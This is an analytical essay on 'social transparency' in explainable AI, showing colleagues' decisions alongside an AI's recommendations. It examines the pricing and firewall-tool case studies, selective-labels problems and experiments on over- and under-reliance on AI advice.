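An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the colleagues' decisions the same and changing their reasons. One group would see Jess's original comment. A second would see the same discount with a reason that had clearly expired, such as a one-off offer to make up for a service failure that has since been fixed. People who weigh the reasons would cut the price less in the second group, while people who copy, or who only want protection from blame, would cut it about as much in both. A third group would see no records, to measure how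 much confidence rises just from talking.

Ehsan and colleagues write that their insights "should be interpreted as formative instead of evaluative", meaning that the interviews were supposed to help shape a design and could not establish whether it works. They also say that the findings depend on the scenario they wrote, and that researchers still need to study how the display affects trust over long periods of use. In the abstract, they say only that social transparency can "potentially" calibrate trust in AI.

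In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), Ehsan and Riedl, who both worked on the original paper, drop that caution and write that the study found that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust in the AI's performance. The interviews can't support this stronger claim. The researchers asked participants to rate their confidence in a price, but not their trust in the tool. And because the tool existed only as a picture, it had no real error rate that their trust could match.

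## What happened when a company added it to its pricing tool?

The people in the interviews reacted to a picture of a pricing tool. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a company with a real one that hardly any of its sellers used. Use rose from 10% to 87% after sellers could see what their colleagues had done with the tool's prices.

SalesCorp and Kuro are pseudonyms for the company and its pricing tool. SalesCorp is one of the hundred largest US companies by revenue and sells hardware, software and cloud infrastructure to other businesses. A typical sale is worth between $500,000 and $2 million. The price depends on things like the client's size, its past budgets and how long it has been a customer.

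### Why sellers ignored Kuro

SalesCorp spent $5 million on Kuro. It built about 70% of the tool in-house, and outside vendors built the rest. It introduced Kuro to sellers as a "virtual experienced peer who is always there". Sellers saw each recommended price alongside the three factors that had influenced it most and a confidence score between 0 and 100%. Kuro's reported accuracy was 90%.

Only 10% of sellers used Kuro, and only 2% of those found it useful, which is about one seller in 500. The company recruited one of the paper's authors, and they worked on the problem together for a year. The researchers ran interviews, workshops and card exercises to find out why people weren't using Kuro.

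Less experienced sellers tended to see the tool, Kuro, as "godlike". They felt they had no standing to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. Too much trust led them to rely on it too little. A manager who saw only the usage figures might have concluded that these sellers needed to trust Kuro more, but more trust would have made the problem worse.

More experienced sellers felt they "knew better", and they may have been right. Ehsan and colleagues don't compare these sellers' prices with Kuro's or explain what made a price accurate. If SalesCorp scored Kuro against the prices its sellers had charged in the past, 90% accuracy would mean Kuro was good at imitating sellers, and a veteran would gain little from it.

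The model explanation didn't help either group much. One seller didn't know what to do with the numbers and asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" A score of 80% could mean that the client will probably accept the price, or that the price is probably close to the best one. These are different, since a client might well accept a price that is far too low.

Rejecting a price also took a lot of work because it led to audits and escalations. Entry-level sellers didn't know how far from Kuro's price they could go. The tool's designers had assumed one person would work with one AI, but a team of about five sellers of different ranks typically served each client. Sellers got around this by walking over to ask their teammates.

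Finally, sellers saw the technical staff as "invaders" who wanted to automate them out of their jobs.

Colleagues' records could help with several of these problems. A junior seller who sees that a senior one charged 5% less than Kuro recommended learns that people overrule the tool, and roughly by how much. But the records wouldn't shorten the audits, and they might even worsen the fear of automation, since the company would be asking sellers to write down what they know.

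### The spreadsheet and the redesign

Sellers told the researchers that they wanted to know how others had acted on Kuro's recommendations. Junior sellers, for example, wanted to see what a senior person had done and why.

The researchers tested a simple version of the idea before proposing any changes to the software. They asked sellers to pin a shared spreadsheet in their channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and to add an entry whenever Kuro made a borderline recommendation. Each entry gave the case's ID, whether the seller had accepted or rejected the price, and a justification about as long as a tweet. Within a week, the spreadsheet had over 400 entries. Sellers liked the short format and started adding "+1" to comments they found useful, which wasn't part of the original design. Engagement rose from 10% to 42%.

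This is the most informative part of the case, because the engineering changes to Kuro came later. Sellers had to leave their usual workflow to read or write an entry, but in interviews they said that seeing their colleagues' decisions was worth the trouble.

Some of the rise, though, may have come from the researchers' request to fill in the spreadsheet, because sellers had to look at Kuro's price before they could log what they did with it. New schemes also tend to do best in their first week.

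The spreadsheet seems, from the researchers' description, to have left out sales outcomes. A junior seller could see that a senior colleague had rejected a price, but not whether the client had signed. The "+1" votes only showed that colleagues liked the reason given.

Logging only borderline cases could also mislead readers about the tool. Suppose 10% of prices are borderline, and sellers reject 60% of those and accept all the others. They would then reject 6% of Kuro's prices overall, but a newcomer reading the spreadsheet would see a rejection rate of 60%.

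After the spreadsheet caught on, the researchers worked with staff on a permanent version. It showed colleagues' decisions next to Kuro's price and its model explanation, using the four Ws that Ehsan and colleagues proposed in 2021. Engagement reached 87%, and sellers said they understood Kuro better now that they could see its recommendations alongside what people had done.

Ehsan and colleagues give far less detail about this version than about the spreadsheet. They don't say how the software chose which records to show, whether it included outcomes, or how long after the launch they measured engagement. So other companies can't learn from this case how to find and summarise records.

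### Did sellers set better prices?

The researchers never define engagement. If it means opening the tool, engagement could be 87% even if sellers rejected all of Kuro's prices.

Suppose instead that it means charging the recommended price, and that Kuro really is right 90% of the time. The rise from 10% to 87% would then mean that Kuro set the price in 77 more sales out of every 100. If sellers working alone get the price right 80% of the time, the company gains about eight good prices per 100 sales. If they get it right 95% of the time, it loses about four. We can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how often the sellers got the price right on their own.

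Ideally, the records would help sellers accept Kuro's good prices and reject its bad ones. Checking this requires knowing how often sellers did each, but Ehsan and colleagues report only overall engagement. They also don't mention SalesCorp making it easier to overrule the tool, so some of the new users may have been accepting prices to avoid an audit.

The junior sellers are a particular worry because they trusted Kuro too much. This did little harm while they stayed away from it, but once they started using it, they could easily go from relying on it too little to relying on it too much. The records were supposed to prevent this by showing them examples of people who disagreed with the tool. That may have worked, but the researchers report no measurements of trust before and after.

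Measuring the quality of prices would have been much harder than measuring use. If sellers won 30% of their bids before the change and 35% after it, the company would need about 1,400 bids in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to check that sellers hadn't won the extra bids by giving up profit.

The study also had no comparison group, and a lot else happened at SalesCorp that year. The researchers held two workshops with 28 staff each, including engineers, product managers and vice-presidents, where they introduced a broader view of explainable AI. They documented Kuro's data and questioned its vendors. They also asked sellers about their grievances, and sellers who had thought of the technical staff as invaders may have become more willing to try the tool once someone was listening to them.

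The company could have separated these effects by giving the records to a random half of its sales teams first and to the rest a few months later. It would have had to randomise whole teams because teammates would tell each other what they had seen.

The researchers were also evaluating their own idea. Ehsan, the lead author, had led the paper that proposed social transparency, and the company had brought in one of the researchers to fix the problem. The study uses pseudonyms, as research inside companies often does, so outsiders can't ask SalesCorp for its account.

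In their limitations section, Ehsan and colleagues call for tests in more domains, and in settings where a tool's users and developers work for different organisations. They don't discuss the missing comparison group, though their main aim was to present a method for finding mismatches between what an AI system can do and what the people around it need. Kuro was one of the cases they developed it from.

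### A prototype for mental health clinicians

The second case shows demand for colleagues' records, but nobody had built a display of them. One author worked for a year with a large health system in the northeastern United States on a prototype that used AI to analyse Facebook data volunteered by mental health patients. The researchers tested it in 13 individual interviews and in focus groups with 13 participants.

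Clinicians could see what the AI had inferred about a patient, but not how their colleagues had used it. A therapist might notice signs of worsening symptoms that the psychiatrist had not used, and have no way to tell why. Participants felt strongly that a future version should show these decisions, and the researchers suggest views filtered by the patient's symptoms or risk factors.

These clinicians share a patient, so a colleague's reason would concern the same case. They wouldn't have to decide which past cases are similar, which makes this a more natural use for the records than pricing.

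### Atlas, a tool for managing firewalls

In the third case, the company did show colleagues' decisions. SecureCorp, also a pseudonym, is a Fortune 500 cybersecurity company that had spent $10 million on Atlas, an AI system that helps analysts find firewall ports people have forgotten to close. Atlas had a reported accuracy of 92%, but engagement was only 2%.

The researchers shadowed ten analysts for two weeks and then interviewed them. Everyone knew that the company had fired Julie, an analyst, after she followed a mistaken recommendation to close some ports. Her colleague Simon asked why he should trust "something that has no skin in the game".

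The analysts helped design a display to go next to Atlas's explanations, and they adapted the four Ws to their work. They replaced names with years of experience to protect privacy. They wanted to know whether the earlier decision had dealt with the threat, and when the company had last updated the dataset. They agreed on a standard template for recording reasons, which would keep the entries consistent, whereas participants in the workshops behind the 2021 paper had wanted free text.

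Engagement reached 93% within a month of deployment and averaged 94% over the next four months. Because it stayed high, novelty is a less likely explanation here than it is for SalesCorp's spreadsheet.

But SecureCorp changed several other things. Its leaders renegotiated liability terms with the model's vendor, which reduced the burden on analysts, and the company revised its training to tell new employees about the change. Analysts led an education campaign, and the researchers told them what the system could and couldn't do, including how often the data could be updated.

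According to Ehsan and colleagues, learning about these limits "alone recalibrated their trust in AI", and the new liability terms gave the analysts "psychological relief". Both happened before the display existed. If analysts had ignored Atlas because they were afraid of ending up like Julie, those terms addressed that fear more directly than a list of colleagues' decisions could. The display may also have had a large effect, but the engagement figures can't separate it from the effects of the earlier changes.

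The researchers conclude that the records "appropriately calibrated" the analysts' trust. They followed the analysts through interviews, surveys and workshops, but they don't report how often analysts accepted Atlas's advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

The researchers also held a two-day workshop with 23 SecureCorp employees, who were mostly enthusiastic about the researchers' method for diagnosing problems. The employees were engineers, designers, managers and compliance officers, and none were analysts. Their enthusiasm for the method is weak evidence about whether analysts made better decisions with the display.

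### One firewall project or two?

Atlas closely resembles the firewall tool that Ehsan described to The Gradient.

| | Atlas, in the paper by Ehsan and colleagues | The firewall tool, in Ehsan's interview with The Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | About 90% |
| Engagement before | 2% | Under 2% |
| Engagement after | 93% within a month, then 94% on average | 96% |
| Incident | The company fired Julie after she closed ports on the AI's advice | The same |

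These are probably the same project, although neither account says so. The engagement figures could differ because Ehsan measured at a different time or was speaking from memory. In his essay for The Gradient, he gives no number and writes only that engagement "shot through the roof".

If the firewall work and the SecureCorp case are the same project, there are only two known deployments, at SalesCorp and SecureCorp. The SecureCorp case would also be a weaker test of the idea, because the idea came partly from the firewall work. Ehsan told The Gradient that the firewall company was already using many of the four Ws when his team wrote the 2021 paper.

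The two accounts also explain the rise differently. In the essay and the interview, Ehsan attributes it to social transparency and doesn't mention the liability terms or the new training. Someone who knew only the essay and the interview would credit the display for everything that changed at the company.

### Has anyone else tried it?

As of October 2026, researchers independent of Ehsan and his collaborators appear not to have published any deployment or replication. Companies may be using similar displays without writing about them, since a shared spreadsheet is easy to set up.

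Ehsan told The Gradient in 2021 that he had been working with radiation oncologists for more than two years and was exploring social transparency in their field. Three years later, *Explainable AI Reloaded* still cited the original interview study as evidence of the benefits and added no results from a new workplace.

He also said in the interview that not all projects work out, which is normal for consulting. But researchers and companies have more reason to write up a tool that went from 10% to 87% than one that stayed at 10%, so the published cases might look much the same even if the display had failed at several other companies.

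## What can colleagues' records tell a user about an AI?

Ehsan and colleagues hope that records will help people calibrate their trust in an AI. But a record contains several kinds of information, and some are much better evidence than others of whether the current recommendation is right.

| Information | On the pricing screen | What a seller can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | How many colleagues sold at the recommended price | How reliable the tool is on average |
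| A fact the model lacks | Jess's comment about the pandemic | Why this price may be wrong |
| Similar past cases | Earlier deals with Scout | How the tool does with clients like this one |
| Endorsement | Whether colleagues accepted the price | What other people thought of it |

Jess's record includes a fact the model lacked, an earlier deal with the same client, and a director's verdict on the price. It doesn't add to the tool's track record, because she never charged the price it recommended.

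### The tool's track record

Suppose three sellers charged the recommended price and one of them made the sale. A seller who has no idea how often the tool's prices succeed might start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After one success and two failures, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a success rate $\theta$ proportional to

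$$\theta\,(1-\theta)^2.$$

The average of this distribution is 40%, and 95% of the probability lies between about 7% and 81%. The seller can rule out a tool that almost always fails or almost always succeeds, but not much else. With ten sales in 30 attempts, the 95% interval would be about 19% to 51%, and with 100 in 300, about 28% to 39%. A large company could collect 300 attempts across all its clients, but not for Scout alone.

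People can learn how far to trust an AI if they get enough feedback. In the *Learning to Trust* (2026) experiments, participants judged whether an AI was correct and immediately found out if they were right. They learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence, and even for an AI that was less accurate when it was more confident. Sellers get much worse feedback, because they often learn outcomes late or not at all.

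Recent failures may also affect people more than they should. An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that seeing outcomes tended to raise people's trust in an AI over time, but lowered it after a bad result. If colleagues' results have the same effect, a lost sale at the top of a list of three results could discourage a seller from using a good tool.

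### Prices nobody tested

More records would still leave gaps in the track record. If a client turns down the tool's price of $100, nobody learns whether they would have paid $90 or had already chosen a competitor. If the seller charges $90 instead, nobody learns whether the client would have paid $100.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes these two problems. In the lost sale, the company sees the outcome of only one of the possible decisions, whereas in the rejected recommendation it never sees the outcome it needs to judge the tool. The second problem, called "selective labels", often comes up in research on bail, where courts can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if they release that defendant.

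D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting as a graduate student for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. The company had repayment data only for the loans that loan officers had approved. He could check whether the borrower defaulted if the AI would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but he had no outcome to check if the AI would have approved a loan that an officer refused.

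In the earlier case, seven of ten colleagues rejected the tool's price and only one of the other three made the sale. The tool's price would have worked in one case out of ten if none of those seven colleagues' clients would have paid it, and in eight if all of them would have. The records are therefore compatible with any success rate from 10% to 80%.

Unlike the interval from three attempts, this range would be just as wide with 10,000 records if sellers still rejected 70% of the tool's prices. D'Amour gives the equivalent result for loans, where the uncertainty about the AI is proportional to the share of applicants it would have approved but the officers refused.

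The success rate among the prices that sellers did charge isn't a reliable measure of how good the tool's prices are overall. Sellers will tend to reject the tool's price for clients they know are struggling and charge it to healthier ones, which makes the tool look better than it is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can get an exact answer if the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing, and if every kind of case had some chance of its outcome being recorded and some chance of it being missing. When decision makers act on information that isn't in the data, researchers may get only a range of possible answers.

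This is awkward for social transparency, because colleagues' private knowledge is the reason for having the records. Comments help by revealing some of that knowledge. A reader who sees why Jess offered a discount can treat her rejection as evidence about Scout during the pandemic, rather than as evidence against the tool in general.

Disagreement among colleagues is useful here. If some sellers are more willing than others to charge the tool's price, the company sees what happens in cases where the cautious ones would have rejected it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with the opposite situation, in which experts all decide alike and nobody can assess how accurate people or machines are on the cases without outcomes. If every seller gave hospitals a discount, a newcomer would see unanimous rejection of the tool's hospital prices and might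 think the evidence against them was overwhelming, even though nobody had ever tried one.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that the problem is widespread, especially where decisions screen people in or out. It probably affects the firewall tool too, since an analyst who closes a port never learns whether an attacker would have used it.

### Which recommendation is the exception?

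Even if the seller knew that the tool was right 80% of the time, the figure would be the same for every client, so it couldn't make her more careful with those for whom the tool is likely to be wrong. An overall track record therefore can't give her what *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) calls resolution, meaning that trust changes when the system's trustworthiness changes.

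A colleague's record can help a user judge a particular recommendation if it contains a relevant fact that the model lacks. Suppose a pricing tool is right 80% of the time overall but has no data on which clients have frozen their budgets. These clients make up 5% of the total, and the tool's price is right for only 10% of them, compared with about 84% of the others. A seller who learns from a colleague's record that her client's budget is frozen should lower her estimate of the chance that the tool's price is right from 80% to 10%. If her own prices are right 60% of the time, she should overrule the tool.

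If she did this for every client with a frozen budget and followed the tool for the rest, she would be right 82.5% of the time instead of 80%. The average gain is small because the problem is rare, but her accuracy for the affected clients would rise from 10% to 60%. Learning that the tool's overall accuracy was 75% instead of 80% wouldn't change any of her decisions, because the tool would still be more accurate than she is.

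She also doesn't need many records to benefit. One comment about a frozen budget is enough to make her ask the client whether it is still frozen. If she can't ask, she should overrule the tool only if she thinks the chance that the freeze applies is above about 32%. So if the comment is old and the budget has probably recovered, she should follow the tool.

Records of similar past cases are more specific than an overall track record but less specific than a fact about the current case. If the tool does badly with small banks, a seller whose client is a small bank learns more from the small-bank records than from the overall figure. But the more closely the past cases have to match hers, the fewer there will be. She may start with 300 attempts and an interval of 28% to 39%, then narrow the search to her own client and have only three attempts and an interval of 7% to 81%.

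Even a few similar cases can be useful if they prompt her to look for the relevant difference. Three lost sales to small banks are too few to show how well the tool handles small banks, but they give her a good reason to find out what those banks had in common.

### What one colleague's acceptance is worth

Endorsement is often the easiest information to collect, because the software can log whether colleagues accepted a recommendation and they don't have to write anything. How useful it is depends on how well those colleagues spot the AI's mistakes.

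Suppose they accept 90% of its correct recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. A user who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right sees that one colleague accepted the recommendation. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.90}{0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.70} \approx 0.84.$$

A colleague's acceptance is weak evidence that a recommendation is correct, because the colleague would probably have accepted a wrong one too. A rejection would be much stronger evidence. It would lower the probability that the recommendation is correct to about 57%, because colleagues reject wrong recommendations three times as often as correct ones. A display that gives acceptances and rejections equal prominence could therefore make the more useful evidence easy to miss.

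An acceptance rate of 70% for wrong advice is plausible. In a pilot study of lending decisions in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time without an explanation and 70.9% of the time when they also saw the outcome that the AI predicted. Most of the difference came from recommendations not to lend, shown with a predicted bad outcome. The evidence for that effect was fairly weak (p = 0.08). If the effect is real, it is unfortunate, because a lender who refuses a loan never finds out that the advice was wrong.

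Ten acceptances would raise the user's belief from 80% to about 98% if the colleagues had judged independently. Colleagues rarely judge independently, because they have all seen the same AI's advice and perhaps one another's decisions.

Real users probably won't follow Bayes' rule. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on advice from an AI, suggests that people may be slow to change their beliefs, and that their response may depend on their confidence and on whether the advice confirms what they already thought. If people treat colleagues' decisions the same way, one colleague's acceptance could affect a seller who likes the tool very differently from one who doesn't.

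### Two routes to trust

The interviews suggested that people can come to trust an AI by thinking through the evidence, which Ehsan and colleagues call the central route, or by relying on social cues, which they call the peripheral route. On the peripheral route, a user may follow an authority such as a director, people in a similar situation, or the majority. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts cause errors when people use them in the wrong situations.

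Liao, who also worked on the 2021 paper, and Sundar develop the idea, arguing that people turn to shortcuts when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the evidence, and that designers should make sure the shortcuts have a sound basis. Their example is an app that diagnoses common diseases and shows patients doctors' ratings of its diagnoses. It is sensible for patients to rely on the ratings because doctors can judge diagnoses that patients can't.

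They also describe a test for whether information on the screen is a good basis for trust. Researchers change how good the AI is and check whether users' trust changes with it. The count of colleagues who accepted the AI's advice would do badly on this test if colleagues behaved as in the calculation above. They would accept 86% of recommendations from an AI that is right 80% of the time. If its accuracy fell to 60%, it would be wrong twice as often, but they would still accept 82%, and a user watching the count would hardly notice the change.

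The count would be much more useful if colleagues accepted 95% of correct recommendations and only 20% of wrong ones. It would then fall from 80% to 65%. So the majority is a good guide when colleagues are good at catching the AI's errors, but a user can't tell from the count whether they are.

Interviewees described "transitive trust", in which people trust an AI because peers they trust use it. This has the same weakness. A radiologist may rightly trust a colleague's judgment, but she also needs to know that the colleague applied that judgment to this recommendation. When an employer requires people to use an AI, as most interviewees' employers did, a colleague's use of it is weak evidence that the colleague trusts it.

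Colleagues' records can also spread distrust. If a respected analyst rejects a recommendation because of something unusual about one client, newcomers may conclude that she distrusts the system. A form could ask colleagues whether they checked a recommendation before accepting it, but people may not want to admit to their employer that they didn't.

### Measured accuracy as an alternative

Instead of showing colleagues' records, a company could tell users how accurate the AI has been on similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney et al., 2025) tested this with 272 people recruited online. Participants read a short profile of a real person from census data, with details such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice rounds and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each guess whether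 it was right.

One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Of those, one group saw only the prediction, another also learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, and a third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The last group saw how accurate the AI was for similar people. To calculate that accuracy, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict where the AI would make mistakes, and used it to sort people into groups. The best version of this second model was right only 66% of the time.

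The researchers chose the AI's errors so that in half of them, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which was a useful warning. In the other half, both figures were misleadingly high. The table shows participants' average scores and their odds of following the AI, compared with people who saw only its prediction. An odds ratio above 1 means they followed it more often.

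| Group | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, figure misleadingly high | AI wrong, figure gave a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Told the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 (not significant) | 1.38 (not significant) |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

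Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them follow it more, but they didn't score significantly better than people working alone. This is to be expected, because an average doesn't help anyone find the cases the AI gets wrong. The groups that saw a figure for each case scored significantly better than people working alone, and slightly better than the AI would have by itself.

The figures for each case also did harm when the AI was wrong but its accuracy for similar people was high. Participants were then more likely to follow it than if they had seen only the prediction. Across all the AI's errors, the effects of the warnings and the misleading figures roughly cancelled out, and neither group followed wrong advice significantly less often. Most of the benefit came from participants following correct advice more often.

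Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing users an AI's accuracy for similar people calibrated their trust slightly better than showing confidence scores. However, the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score. Both results also depend on the researchers' choice to make half of the warnings fail. A company whose figures misled users less often would presumably see a larger benefit.

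Measured accuracy shows an AI's track record better than a handful of colleagues' records do, because the company can calculate it from every case with a known outcome. It also doesn't expose anyone's decisions to their colleagues. But the census data included everyone's income, whereas a pricing tool's data don't include what would have happened at the prices sellers rejected. Calculating accuracy centrally doesn't supply those missing outcomes.

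The second model could also group people only by characteristics in the data. If nobody has recorded which clients have frozen their budgets, software can't work out how accurate the tool is for them, however many sales it analyses. A colleague who has spoken to the client can record the freeze in one sentence. So a company that can afford only part of the display should probably calculate the tool's accuracy itself and ask colleagues for their reasons, especially when they overrule the tool.

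## Does seeing other people's judgments improve reliance on an AI?

Colleagues' records could help a seller who weighs them sensibly, but people may not do so. A few controlled experiments have shown participants other people's judgments alongside an AI's advice. In the most informative of these, participants followed both the AI's wrong advice and its correct advice less often, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

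### Measuring reliance

Suppose an AI labels security alerts as real attacks or false alarms, and an analyst makes the final decision. Her over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that she follows, and her under-reliance is the share of its correct ones that she rejects:

$$O = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations followed}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}} \qquad U = \frac{\text{correct recommendations rejected}}{\text{all correct recommendations}}$$

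If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, her final accuracy is

$$a\,(1-U) + (1-a)\,(1-O).$$

The formula holds only when there are two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves the right one. A seller who rejects a wrong price still has to find a better one, so the second term has to be multiplied by the chance that she does.

Some researchers define "appropriate reliance" as following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that this is the same as accuracy when there are two possible answers and the advice is fixed.

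Trust can rise while accuracy stays the same. In an invented example, an analyst handles 100 alerts with an AI before her company adds colleagues' records to the screen, and another 100 after. The AI is right about 80 of the 100 both times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust in the AI, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct recommendations followed | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
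| Under-reliance | 15% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

She trusts the AI more and follows it more often, but this fixes four of her mistakes and adds four new ones, so her accuracy is unchanged. If the new mistakes came from ignoring real attacks, as the AI advised, the company is worse off.

She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad. She now follows correct advice 30 percentage points more often than wrong advice, down from 45. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which people rely on an AI appropriately if they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, the records made her reliance less appropriate.

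Questionnaires about trust can miss changes in reliance. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI tended to follow its advice more, but the correlation was 0.425, so reported trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

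One weakness of $O$ is that it counts an analyst as over-relying if she already thought an alert was a false alarm and then saw the AI make the same mistake, even if the AI had no influence on her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. This requires asking people for their own answer before they see the advice, and most users never have to give one. Khanna and colleagues asked the medical students for their own answers first, so they could show that explanations led some of them to abandon correct answers.

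### Another person's verdict next to the AI's

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested whether a second opinion improves people's use of an AI. They ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

In one experiment, 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer for each review, and 15 of the 20 answers were right. Three of the four groups also saw one other person's answer, with no explanation and no information about how good that person was at the task.

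Those answers came from 34 workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers picked the three workers who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. Each group saw answers from one of these trios.

All three groups over-relied on the AI less, and under-relied on it more, than the people who saw only its answer. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

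| Whose answers people saw | Peers agreed with the AI | Change in over-reliance | Change in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-agreement peers | 77% | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| Medium-agreement peers | 50% | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| Low-agreement peers | 30% | −0.44 | +0.22 |

With the high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. That looks like a good trade, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller change applied to three times as many reviews. The net effect on accuracy was

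$$0.25 \times 12.0 - 0.75 \times 6.1 \approx -1.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

which was too small to be statistically significant. If the two changes stayed the same size, second opinions would help with any AI that is right less than about 66% of the time, and hurt with a better one. Lu and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that the more accurate the AI is, the more likely second opinions are to do harm. A company that has bought a tool with 90% accuracy should therefore worry about this more than a company with a mediocre one.

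### Why the second opinions didn't help

People reacted much more strongly to a peer who disagreed with the AI than to one who agreed. The researchers fitted a statistical model of when people followed the AI. For a typical participant and review, it gives the following estimates for the high-agreement peers.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
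| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

Seeing a peer agree with the AI never made people follow it significantly more, and made them follow it less when it was wrong. This is odd, because agreement should be mildly reassuring. Perhaps seeing any second opinion reminded people that the AI could be wrong.

Disagreement is worth taking seriously if the person who disagrees is competent, but many of these peers weren't. Lu and colleagues report how often the peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, we can use these figures to work out how often the peers were right and what a reader could have learned from their answers.

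| | Peers were right | AI was right when the peer agreed | AI was right when the peer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-agreement peers | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Medium-agreement peers | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Low-agreement peers | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The medium-agreement peers did about as well as random guessing, and the low-agreement peers did worse. Knowing whether one of them agreed with the AI was almost no help in judging whether the AI was right, yet participants followed the AI much less often when one of these peers disagreed with it. Even when a high-agreement peer disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right than the peer, so someone with no opinion of their own should still have followed the AI.

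The experiment therefore shows how people use verdicts from strangers of unknown ability, and a good second opinion may still be useful. A seller can see that Jess is a sales director and knows Scout, and would probably give her verdict more weight than a trainee's. But someone who sees only how many colleagues rejected a price is in much the same position as the participants.

The participants also rushed. Each review had at least 280 words, so reading the whole set at an ordinary speed would take more than 20 minutes, but the median participant finished the entire task, including instructions and a questionnaire, in 176 seconds. Most of them can't have read the reviews properly, and people who skim are likely to lean on any verdict they can see. A doctor choosing a treatment would probably read more carefully, but an analyst with 200 alerts to get through might skim too.

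In their main tests, the researchers treated 8,560 decisions as independent, although 428 people made 20 each. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the results look more certain than they are. The model of when people followed the AI accounts for this, and in that model, too, disagreement made people follow the AI less.

Second opinions also changed people's confidence. Participants who saw the low-agreement peers were more confident in their correct decisions than those who saw only the AI, even though these peers were the worst guides. The higher confidence in the pricing interviews may have had no better basis.

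### Does it matter who gave the second opinion?

The second experiment had 516 participants and used the same reviews, AI and peer answers. The researchers told some people that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI, but the label made no significant difference. With either label, people under-relied on the AI more than those who saw only its answer, and accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups with second opinions.

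For social transparency, this is weak evidence about the "who". It suggests that people don't give an anonymous stranger's verdict extra weight just because the stranger is human. The effect of a familiar name or a senior job title is still unknown, though the interviewees reacted strongly to Jess being a director. Companies that can't collect colleagues' opinions could use a second AI instead, or a panel of several AIs like the one in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), but these AIs couldn't report a phone call with the client, as a colleague could.

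### Letting people ask for a second opinion

If disagreement does harm when the AI is right, showing second opinions only when people have doubts might help. In the third experiment, 336 people saw the AI's answer and could click a button to see a peer's answer. Only about a third of those with the button ever clicked it.

Across everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose significantly, but over-reliance no longer fell significantly. The results looked more promising among people who used it. The researchers matched each of the 31 people who asked at least once for a high-agreement peer's opinion with a similar person who had no button.

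| | Similar people without the button | People who asked for a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 61% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% |

Over-reliance fell significantly, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. With low-agreement peers, the 44 people who asked also relied less on wrong advice, but they rejected more correct advice as well.

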